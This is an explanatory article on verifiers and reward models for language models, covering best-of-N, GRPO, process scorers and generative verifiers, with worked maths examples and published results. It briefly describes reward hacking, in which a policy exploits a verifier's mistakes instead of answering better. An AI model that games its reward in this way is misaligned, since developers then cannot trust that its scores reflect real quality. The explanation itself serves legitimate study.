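# Discriminative and generative verifiers for language models, and their roles in training and at test time

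## What do verifiers and reward models do, and when is each used?

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a language model's answer is good. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on others. A verifier can use this variation in two ways. At test time, when people are using the model, it can pick the best of several finished answers. During reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and receives a number (the reward) for each, it can supply the reward. A learned model whose score serves as the reward is called a reward model, and the language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

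Discriminative verifiers read an answer and output a score in one pass. Generative verifiers are language models that give their verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. In principle, either kind can be used in training or at test time, but it is much less clear whether each is better suited to one of these roles.

### Choosing an answer at test time

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem about how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, so together they need 21 a day, or 147 a week. Two versions of the language model GPT-3 got this wrong. The smaller one answered 49, by adding one shepherd's weekly food (35) to the number of bulldogs times seven (14). The larger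 one answered 56, which is the weekly food for one dog of each breed.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. It can always take the most probable token, which gives the same answer every time. It can also sample, which means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs give different solutions. Suppose the policy samples five solutions to the kennel problem and they end in 49, 49, 56, 21 and 147, where 21 is the food for a single day. (The 49 and the 56 are real errors, but the set of five is invented for the example.) The system then has to choose which solution to show the user.

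In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method that needs no verifier. It samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct solutions, even when their reasoning differs, agree on the final answer more often than wrong ones do. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of grade-school maths problems. But it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, as it is for the five kennel solutions, where the method returns 49. In its basic form, it also requires final answers that a program can match, so it cannot choose between two essays.

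Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model itself had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy hardly changed (74.1%), because the model had assigned its solutions nearly equal probabilities. At least for that model, its probabilities did little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, which is a reason to use a separate verifier.

In best-of-N, the policy samples N answers, a verifier scores each, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. For example, if the five sampled answers are 49, 49, 56, 21 and 147, and the verifier scores them 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, best-of-N returns 147, although only one of the five solutions reached it. Cobbe and colleagues set N at 100. The method is based on the hope that checking is easier than solving, which OpenAI, where they worked, gave as one of its reasons in a plain-language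 account of the project. If none of the N answers is right, best-of-N can't return a right answer, however good the verifier is.

This procedure does not change the policy's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If someone asks the kennel question again, the policy is exactly as likely to write 49 as before, and repeating the procedure requires N more samples.

### Changing the policy in reinforcement learning

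Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model's weights. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the objective as the expected total reward over the tokens of an answer. When the verifier judges only complete answers, this reduces to the average of R(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x, over the answers the policy samples. Training shifts probability from answers with lower rewards to those with higher rewards.

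An optimiser that pursues this objective without restraint will push the policy towards any text that scores well, including text that nobody would want to read. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as before, the natural logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.23. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*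 (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, since a learned scorer may be unreliable on text unlike anything it has seen.

There remains the matter of turning rewards into updates. Is a reward of 0.6 good? That depends on how hard the question is. The algorithm that both of these teams used, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

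advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the kennel example, suppose the solution that ends in 147 gets a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right solution gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. GRPO assigns a solution's advantage to each of its tokens, then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so moving the probability very far in a single update brings no extra gain in the objective. If three of the five solutions were right, each of the three would get an advantage of only about +0.8, so a right solution gets more weight when right solutions are rare. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero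 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in that first work and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model. GRPO in its original form keeps a KL penalty but subtracts it from the training objective instead of from the reward. DeepSeek reduced the penalty's weight from 0.04 in the first work to 0.001 in the second, where it also replaced the reference model π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many implementations now omit the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does too. Without the penalty, the policy can move further from the reference model to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

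### Two vocabularies

The two jobs grew up in separate lines of research, and each brought its own word for the judge.

The term "reward model" comes from training on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to apply reinforcement learning to tasks defined only by human judgement, such as writing a good summary. They asked people to pick the best of four texts, trained a model to predict their choices, and used its output as the reward. Stiennon and colleagues did the same on a larger scale for summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to instructions of all kinds and produced InstructGPT. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with enabling the success of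 ChatGPT.

The term "verifier" comes from work on reranking solutions to maths problems. Cobbe and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They used it only for best-of-N selection and did no reinforcement learning with it.

The terms "reward model" and "verifier" have never corresponded neatly to training and test-time use. Stiennon and colleagues already used their reward models for best-of-N selection as well as for training. Later usage is looser still. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes best-of-N as selection by a learned reward model called a "verifier". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), treats the two terms as near-synonyms. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert lists as the newest type of post-training,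 the reward typically comes from an automatic check against a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) calls such a check a "verifier", which returns 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls the same sort of program a "rule-based reward model".

So the name of a system reveals little about what it does. Four properties reveal more, and they can vary separately.

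### Job, target, form and reference

**Job.** A verifier can select or it can reward, and the two make different demands. Best-of-N depends only on which answer comes out on top. GRPO uses every score. Recall the verifier that gave 0.9 to the 147, 0.8 to each 49, and 0.1 to the other two. As a selector it is faultless on this group. Put the same scores through GRPO's formula and the 147 gets an advantage of +1.0, but each of the two 49s gets +0.72, so the update pushes the policy towards a wrong answer as well as the right one. Over many updates the policy can learn to exploit such errors instead of answering better, which is reward hacking. (Liu and colleagues also cover a further job, filtering model-written solutions for use as training data.)

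A verifier may assess either correctness or human preference. Readers may prefer the clearer of two solutions that both reach the correct answer, and they can also prefer a fluent solution that reaches a wrong answer. People rarely disagree about correctness in school maths. When Cobbe and colleagues had contractors solve a sample of their problems afresh, 1.7% still produced disagreement. Preferences are much noisier, and the labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Pan and colleagues argue that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the structure of the algorithm. That seems right for the update itself, since GRPO uses the reward's numerical value regardless of its source.

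A discriminative verifier outputs a score. A generative verifier can give a direct verdict. For example, Zhang and colleagues ask a language model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. A generative verifier can also reason first, writing out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. Given a solution to a kennel problem with a final answer of 56, it might first note that the arithmetic covers only one dog of each breed. The probability of "Yes" after this reasoning can also serve as a score, so all three kinds of verifier can rank answers or supply rewards.

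**Reference answer.** Many training problems come with a known correct answer. If the verifier is given that answer, say 147, it mostly has to compare the solution's answer with it, whereas without a reference it has to work out whether the solution is right. The same model can do both. DeepSeek-V3's learned reward model checked answers against a reference where one existed, and judged from the question and answer alone where none did, as in creative writing. At test time there is normally no reference, because someone who already had the answer would not need to ask the policy.

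Four familiar systems fall on this grid as follows.

| System | Usual job | Target | Form of output | Sees a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model of RLHF | Rewarding | Human preference | Score | No |
| Maths verifier of 2021 | Selecting | Correctness | Score | No (only its training labels depended on one) |
| Answer-matching program | Rewarding | Correctness | Pass or fail, by rule | Yes |
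| LLM judge | Either, also evaluation and labelling | Either | Direct verdict, or reasoning then verdict | Sometimes |

An LLM judge is a language model that has been prompted, but not specifically trained, to grade answers. An answer-matching program is neither discriminative nor generative, because it uses no learned model.

Real projects combine methods from different rows of the table. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek prompted an existing model to compare each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomised. The company kept 66,000 pairs that showed a clear difference and used them to train a reward model that outputs scores. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, that model rewarded helpfulness on general requests, while rule-based checks graded maths, code and logic.

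### Does form determine stage?

Compute is one reason, though not a conclusive one, to use discriminative verifiers in training and reasoning verifiers at test time. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers to grade. It graded them with rules. A discriminative verifier could also score that many answers quickly, whereas a reasoning verifier would have to write a critique of each one. At test time there may be only a few dozen candidates per question, so a slower verifier seems practical.

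But one can argue the opposite from the same facts. A mistake at test time spoils one answer, while a mistake in training alters the policy for every later question, so careful judgement may be more valuable in training. The compute a verifier uses for reasoning at test time could also be used to draw more samples from the policy. Which argument is stronger depends on how accurate each kind of verifier is, how much compute its judgements take, and how reliable they remain once a policy is training against them.

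## How does a discriminative verifier score an answer?

Developers usually build a discriminative verifier by modifying a language model to return one number for a whole solution instead of a probability for every possible next token. They then train it on solutions they already know to be good or bad.

### From sampled solutions to a score

Training examples are easy to produce when the problems have known answers. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a GPT-3 model on their 7,500 training problems, so that it learned the basic skills and the format. They stopped after two passes through the problems, because after that the model's solutions became less varied, and the verifier needs a wide variety of correct and incorrect solutions to learn from. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in all, and labelled each one automatically by its final answer. In the kennel problem,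 a solution that ends in 147 would get the label 1, and solutions that end in 49, 56 or 21 would get 0.

Some labels of this kind are wrong. A solution can reach 147 through two mistakes that cancel out, and the program will still mark it correct.

The next step is to get a single number out of the model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. Its last layer converts the hidden state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is a raw score that the model then turns into a probability. In the usual design, according to Liu and colleagues, developers replace that last layer with a scalar head, a single set of weights w that converts the hidden state h into one score:

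s = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding the results; b is a constant that the model also learns. Cobbe and colleagues instead kept the original last layer, reserved one special token in the vocabulary, and used that token's logit as the score after a learned scaling and shift. The other logits could still predict words, so they also kept training the verifier as a language model, which improved the verifier.

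With either design, the verifier produces a score, s, in one pass through the problem and the solution. The sigmoid function, r = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then maps s to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, respectively.

### Cross-entropy and Bradley–Terry

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the verifier's outputs are. For labels of "correct" and "incorrect", the standard choice is binary cross-entropy:

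loss = −[c log r + (1 − c) log(1 − r)]

Here c is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. If the verifier outputs r = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a correct solution and 2.30 for an incorrect one, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

This loss pushes r towards the probability that a solution is correct. Suppose the verifier can't distinguish between ten solutions, so it has to give them all the same r, and seven of them are correct. The average loss is 0.76 at r = 0.9 and 0.69 at r = 0.5, with a minimum of 0.61 at r = 0.7, the true share of correct solutions. Cobbe and colleagues instead used the squared difference between r and c, which has its minimum at the same r, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

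The score is an accurate probability only for the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained their discriminative verifiers on equal numbers of each. If a policy gets one solution in five right, a score of 0.5 from such a verifier corresponds to a real probability of about 0.2. This mismatch doesn't change the ranking of solutions to a given problem, so best-of-N is unaffected.

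Human preferences usually come as comparisons, with no absolute label. For these, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people made. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the model gives A a 0.82 probability of being preferred. The loss is then 0.20 if people preferred A and 1.70 if they preferred B.

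The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change the loss either. A score of 2.0 for an essay and 1.0 for a maths solution therefore doesn't mean that the essay is the better answer. Scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, where they rank the answers and indicate how large the gaps are. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) includes this ranking in its definition of a reward model, under which responses with higher rewards are preferable for a fixed prompt.

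Bradley–Terry scores are only meaningful relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. This limitation matters less for a verifier's two main jobs than for applying a threshold. Best-of-N needs only the order of the answers, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out. A threshold might be used to show an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct. A verifier trained with cross-entropy gives a number that can at least be compared with 90%, whereas a Bradley–Terry score would first need calibrating against answers already known to be right or wrong.

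### The results of 2021

Cobbe and colleagues tested their verifiers on two sizes of GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (learned weights). When a 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among 100 solutions from a policy of the same size, the pair did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model answering once. The verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. It did not help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was probably because it learned to recognise the correct answers to those problems before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

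Sampling more solutions improved accuracy up to about 400 per problem, after which accuracy began to fall. Each extra sample may be correct, but it may also be a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly, and best-of-N returns whichever solution scores highest. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions helped. The best number to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

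A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took the success of small verifiers as a hint that verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. A simpler explanation is that a small policy more often fails to write any correct solution.

They also compared two ways of training a verifier. One verifier predicted correctness only at the end of the solution, and the other predicted it after every token, using the solution's final label as the target each time. The verifier that predicted after every token learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, while the other soon showed signs of overfitting. They guessed that predicting throughout the solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

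### Grading each step

Even when the verifier makes a prediction at every token, the label still reflects only whether the final answer is correct. A solution with twenty steps and one mistake gets a single 0, and the verifier has to learn from many such examples which steps were at fault. This is hardest on difficult problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information.

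An alternative is to label each step of the solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. "Outcome scorer" and "process scorer" are plainer names, since both models can be used to select answers as well as to provide rewards. A process scorer still needs only one pass, in which it makes a prediction at the end of each step, and its loss is the same cross-entropy summed over the steps.

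Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to supply the step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions with wrong answers that the current process scorer had rated highly, and they retrained the scorer between rounds. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient.

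Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct, if the steps are treated as independent. The product slightly penalises long solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and thirty give 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference in their tests (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

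That 78.2% came from choosing one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process scorer's lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 samples each, the process scorer got 72.9% right, the outcome scorer 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two scorers had learned from different solutions, however, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues then trained small scorers on identical solutions, using their large process scorer in place of human labellers. The scorers trained on step labels still did clearly better. Outcome labels from the large scorer also worked better than labels from checking the final answer, so at least part of the weakness of ordinary outcome scorers comes from training on solutions that reach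 the right answer by bad reasoning.

The process scorer also made mistakes, such as accepting a wrong count in a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour. The correct count is ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either one.

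### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with automatic ones in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and checked each final answer. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

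In the kennel solution that ended in 49, the first step calculated that one shepherd needs 35 kilograms a week. A model continuing from there might still multiply by three. If three of eight completions reach 147, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. After the second step, which multiplied the number of bulldogs by seven, perhaps no completion would reach 147, and both labels would be 0. (These counts are invented.) The labels therefore measure whether a solution can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of reaching the right answer.

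Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand to check the procedure. With four completions per step, the hard labels were correct 86% of the time. More completions made the labels less accurate, because with enough completions, one will reach the right answer even from a bad step.

With 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their process scorer selected a correct solution for 47.0% of the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for the outcome scorer and 45.4% for self-consistency. On GSM8K, the figures were 93.3%, 92.6% and 88.2%, respectively. The process scorer's advantage over the outcome scorer was much smaller than Lightman and colleagues reported, though the policies and training data also differed.

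Noise in the labels may be part of the explanation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from completions gave worse results than labels from people or from an LLM judge. Keeping only the solutions where the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was left about 40% of 860,000 examples. The scorer trained on this smaller set was much better at finding errors than the one trained on all the completion labels, but the two were about equally good at choosing among finished solutions. Finding the faulty step and picking the best answer are evidently different skills, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

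Peiyi Wang and colleagues also used their process scorer to reward the policy after every step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while rewards from an outcome scorer raised it to 81.8%. After this training, the process scorer was worse than self-consistency at choosing among the policy's solutions to MATH problems (41.1% against 42.3%), although it had been better before. They concluded that the scorer was no longer strong enough for the improved policy. Liu and colleagues review other work that found severe reward hacking with process scorers.

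### Using step scores to guide a search

Best-of-N completes every solution before judging any, even those with an early mistake. A process scorer can judge unfinished solutions, so it can guide the policy during generation. In beam search, the system keeps a few partial solutions, say four. The policy proposes several next steps for each, the scorer grades them, and the system keeps the best four and repeats until the solutions are complete. Greedy search keeps only one. Both methods discard the rest permanently, so they can lose a correct line of reasoning because of one low score. Tree search can return to a branch it had left, but this takes more computation and time.

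The accuracy of a beam search depends heavily on the quality of its scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports beam searches on 500 MATH problems with several scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. With four partial solutions and an expansion width of four, accuracy was 74.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a published process scorer from the Qwen family of models, and 54.8% with another process scorer trained on step labels. Tripling the expansion width changed neither figure by more than about one point. A third scorer, OVM, reached 67.9% although it learns to estimate the value of a step from outcome labels alone, so a useful scorer doesn't require step labels, and training on them doesn't guarantee one.

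### Reading the policy's own activations

All these verifiers process a solution's text from the beginning, even though the policy already computed hidden states for that text while writing it. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) introduced a hidden-state reward model that reuses those states. It takes the policy's last-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, passes the sequence through a small network of about 2 million parameters, and outputs one score.

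To train the verifier, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then applied the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. If the kennel problem had one correct solution and four incorrect ones, it would give four pairs. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect give no pairs, so training doesn't use them.

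HSRM was tested on choosing among eight solutions from each of four sizes of the Qwen3 model, on four maths benchmarks. It matched or beat EORM, a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads only text, in 15 of the 16 combinations. It also beat EORM in all six comparisons on solutions from Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points. HSRM nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on GSM8K but did worse on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME, an American maths competition. However, HSRM needed roughly 100,000 times less computation per solution than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

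Li and Zhu's comparison of HSRM with a text-only verifier of about the same size is weak evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness that the text lacks. The text-only verifier chose a correct GSM8K solution 82.2% of the time, against 86.3% for HSRM, and was barely better than chance at ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. But they trained its text encoder from scratch, so it had to learn language and arithmetic from the solutions, while the hidden states came from a model that had already learned both. The larger text-based scorer's strong results on hard problems are also evidence against the claim that the text holds less information. The comparison does show that reusing the policy's computation produces a decent verifier with little extra compute.

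HSRM needs the policy's activations, so someone who has only the text of an answer can't use it. Selection also has a lot of room for improvement. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 87.1% of MATH problems, but HSRM picked a correct one for only 56.8%, and EORM for 52.3%.

### One pass and one number

A discriminative verifier does a fixed amount of computation for a solution of a given length, however hard the solution is to check. It can't redo a suspicious calculation or try the problem another way, and running it a second time returns the same score. A developer can use a bigger network, but then every solution takes more computation to score, including the easy ones.

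In a GSM8K example from Zhang and colleagues, their discriminative verifier gave a wrong solution a score of 0.999. In the problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution uses $10 as the full price of the pair rather than the price of each, so the discounted total is $8 instead of $16, and Tim's monthly savings come out as $42 instead of $34.

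That number does not show what the verifier missed. A process scorer might have given a low score to the step with the $8, which would have shown where to look but not what was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier generated a written check of each step before its verdict, calculated that the bundle costs $16, and rejected the solution.

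## How does a generative verifier work, and how much more accurate is it?

Unlike most discriminative verifiers, a generative verifier keeps the layer that predicts the next token, so it can give its verdict in words. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of a generative verifier called GenRM. The first answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, and the second writes out its reasoning before answering. Comparing them shows how much of the gain in accuracy comes from giving the verdict in words and how much from the reasoning.

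### The probability of "Yes"

For the direct version, Zhang and colleagues added the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after each solution, followed by "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. They then trained the model to predict that last token, the same way it learns to predict any other text. A solution's score is the probability the model gives to "Yes". The word alone would be a poor score for best-of-N, because several of the N solutions might get a "Yes".

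This is closer to a discriminative score than it looks. A language model converts its logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Once training has moved nearly all the probability onto "Yes" and "No", the other tokens drop out:

p("Yes") ≈ e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No)) = sigmoid(z_Yes − z_No)

Each logit is the hidden state multiplied by that token's weights. The difference between two logits is therefore the hidden state multiplied by a single set of weights, which is what a scalar head computes. The loss is also the same, since −log p("Yes") for correct solutions and −log p("No") for incorrect ones add up to binary cross-entropy. The main difference is that the weights for "Yes" and "No" are already meaningful when training starts, while those of a new scalar head are random.

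Unsurprisingly, then, the direct version performed only about as well as the discriminative verifier, or slightly better, on Zhang and colleagues' tasks.

### Checking before the verdict

The second version prompts the verifier with "Let's verify step by step", and the verifier writes a check of the solution, which Zhang and colleagues call a rationale. The verifier is then asked whether the solution is correct, and the score is again the probability of "Yes", now given the rationale as well. Each token of the rationale becomes input for later tokens, so the verdict can use results the verifier has already worked out.

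In the example of Tim's streaming subscriptions, the generative verifier passed the first two steps and found an error in the third, caused by overlooking the word "each". It corrected the error and reached the right saving of $34. It gave the wrong solution a score of 0.0015, while the discriminative verifier gave it 0.999.

A written check can contain mistakes of its own. Because the verifier samples its text, though, a second check of the same solution may avoid them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled K rationales and averaged the results:

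score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

Here p₁ is the probability of "Yes" after the first rationale, p₂ the probability after the second, and so on. In an invented example with K = 4, the checks of a kennel solution that ends in 56 give 0.05, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.02, which average 0.28. The checks of a solution that ends in 147 give 0.98, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.97, which average 0.75. The third checks alone would favor 56, the wrong answer, but the averages favor 147, the right one. Zhang and colleagues call this method majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes.

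They normally used 32 rationales. With that many, an average of 0.0015 for Tim's solution means that no single rationale led to a probability of "Yes" above about 5%. The rationales agreed less on harder problems. One wrong solution to a problem about the equation of a line got 0.438, which is still much better than the discriminative verifier's 0.827. The discriminative verifier also gave 0.04 to a correct solution that the reasoning verifier accepted.

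### Where the training rationales come from

The verifier learns to write checks from examples. A language model can generate these by checking many solutions, but keeping every check that reaches the right verdict would include many worthless ones, because a model that guesses is right half the time.

Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the checks. They gave it a reference solution that had reached the correct answer, so that it could find the faulty step more easily by comparing the two solutions. They discarded checks with the wrong verdict. They also dropped any solution for which half or more of the checks disagreed with the answer-matching program, since the program might have mislabelled it. Verifiers trained on checks written with a reference were better than those trained on checks written without one, and several checks per solution worked better than a single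 check.

The verifier has no access to the reference solution during or after training. Its checks still often include a line headed "Expected Answer" after each step, a format it learned from the examples, but it has to work out that answer itself.

### What reasoning added

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned verifiers from Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated all the solutions to the maths problems, so only the verifier differed between methods. A single solution was correct for 73% of GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose to 93.4% when the 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier chose among 16 solutions. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions, although the verifier was trained only on grade-school maths.

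Those gains are relative to using no verifier at all. The advantage over a discriminative verifier was much smaller, as results on the maths parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, show:

| Exam | One solution | Discriminative verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
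| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The reasoning verifier's lead over the discriminative verifier grows from half a point to 3.5 points as the problems become less like the grade-school maths both were trained on. On MATH, the reasoning verifier needed only about five solutions per problem to match the accuracy the discriminative verifier reached with 32, but it wrote 32 checks for each solution.

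The direct version barely improved on the discriminative one, so most of the gain came from the reasoning rather than the token format. That gain includes the effect of better training data, because the reasoning verifier learned from checks that a larger model wrote with a reference solution in view, while the other verifiers learned only from labels. Prompting a model to reason without training it as a verifier was not enough. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write 32 checks of each solution, was a worse verifier than the smaller Gemma models trained on its checks.

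The format does have another use. A model that verifies by writing text can also train on writing solutions, with a combined loss:

loss = loss on verification + λ × loss on writing correct solutions

With λ at 1/4 for GSM8K, this joint training made both the direct and the reasoning version better verifiers, but too much solution-writing made them worse again. A model trained to verify as well as solve was also more likely to produce at least one correct solution among its samples than a model trained only to solve. This effect was larger on two word puzzles, where a program had written flawless checks for training, than on GSM8K. Joint training can also help discriminative verifiers, since Cobbe and colleagues' scorer improved when they kept training it to predict words.

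These models are now old, and current ones solve nearly all of GSM8K without a verifier. The percentages matter less today than whether the ranking of the methods still holds.

### One answer at a time, or two

A generative verifier can express its verdict in many forms. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, distinguishes pointwise verdicts, such as "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", from pairwise ones, such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2".

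Pairwise judging suits the available data, because most human preference labels are comparisons. It becomes awkward with more than two answers. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 judgements, against 16 pointwise ones, and the results may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the judge's preferences do follow the Bradley–Terry model, a probability p that A beats B converts to a difference in scores:

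s_A − s_B = log [p / (1 − p)]

*RRC* (2026) takes another route, treating ranking as the strength of generative reward models and building rewards from their rankings without scalar scores.

Pairwise judges can also change their verdict when the two answers swap places. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, a judge often gets credit only if it is right in both orders. In figures collected in *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter pairwise version of J1, a family of judges from 2025, scored 42.0% on JudgeBench, while the pointwise version scored 57.7%. On another benchmark of correctness, the pairwise version led by 59.2% to 53.8%. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring rule. A pairwise judge that guesses independently in each order is right in both only 25% of the time, whereas a pointwise judge scores each answer separately,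 so order doesn't affect it and it gets 50% by guessing.

In pointwise judging, the verifier may apply a different standard to each answer. To address this, Hu and colleagues had Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, write its criteria before seeing any answer and then apply them to every answer. Compared with scoring directly, this raised accuracy from 90.0% to 90.6% on RewardBench, which has two answers per prompt; from 76.7% to 79.8% on RewardBench 2, which has four; and from 79.8% to 83.0% on RM-Bench, which has six. Most of the gain on RewardBench 2 came from writing explicit criteria, and keeping them the same for every answer added another point.

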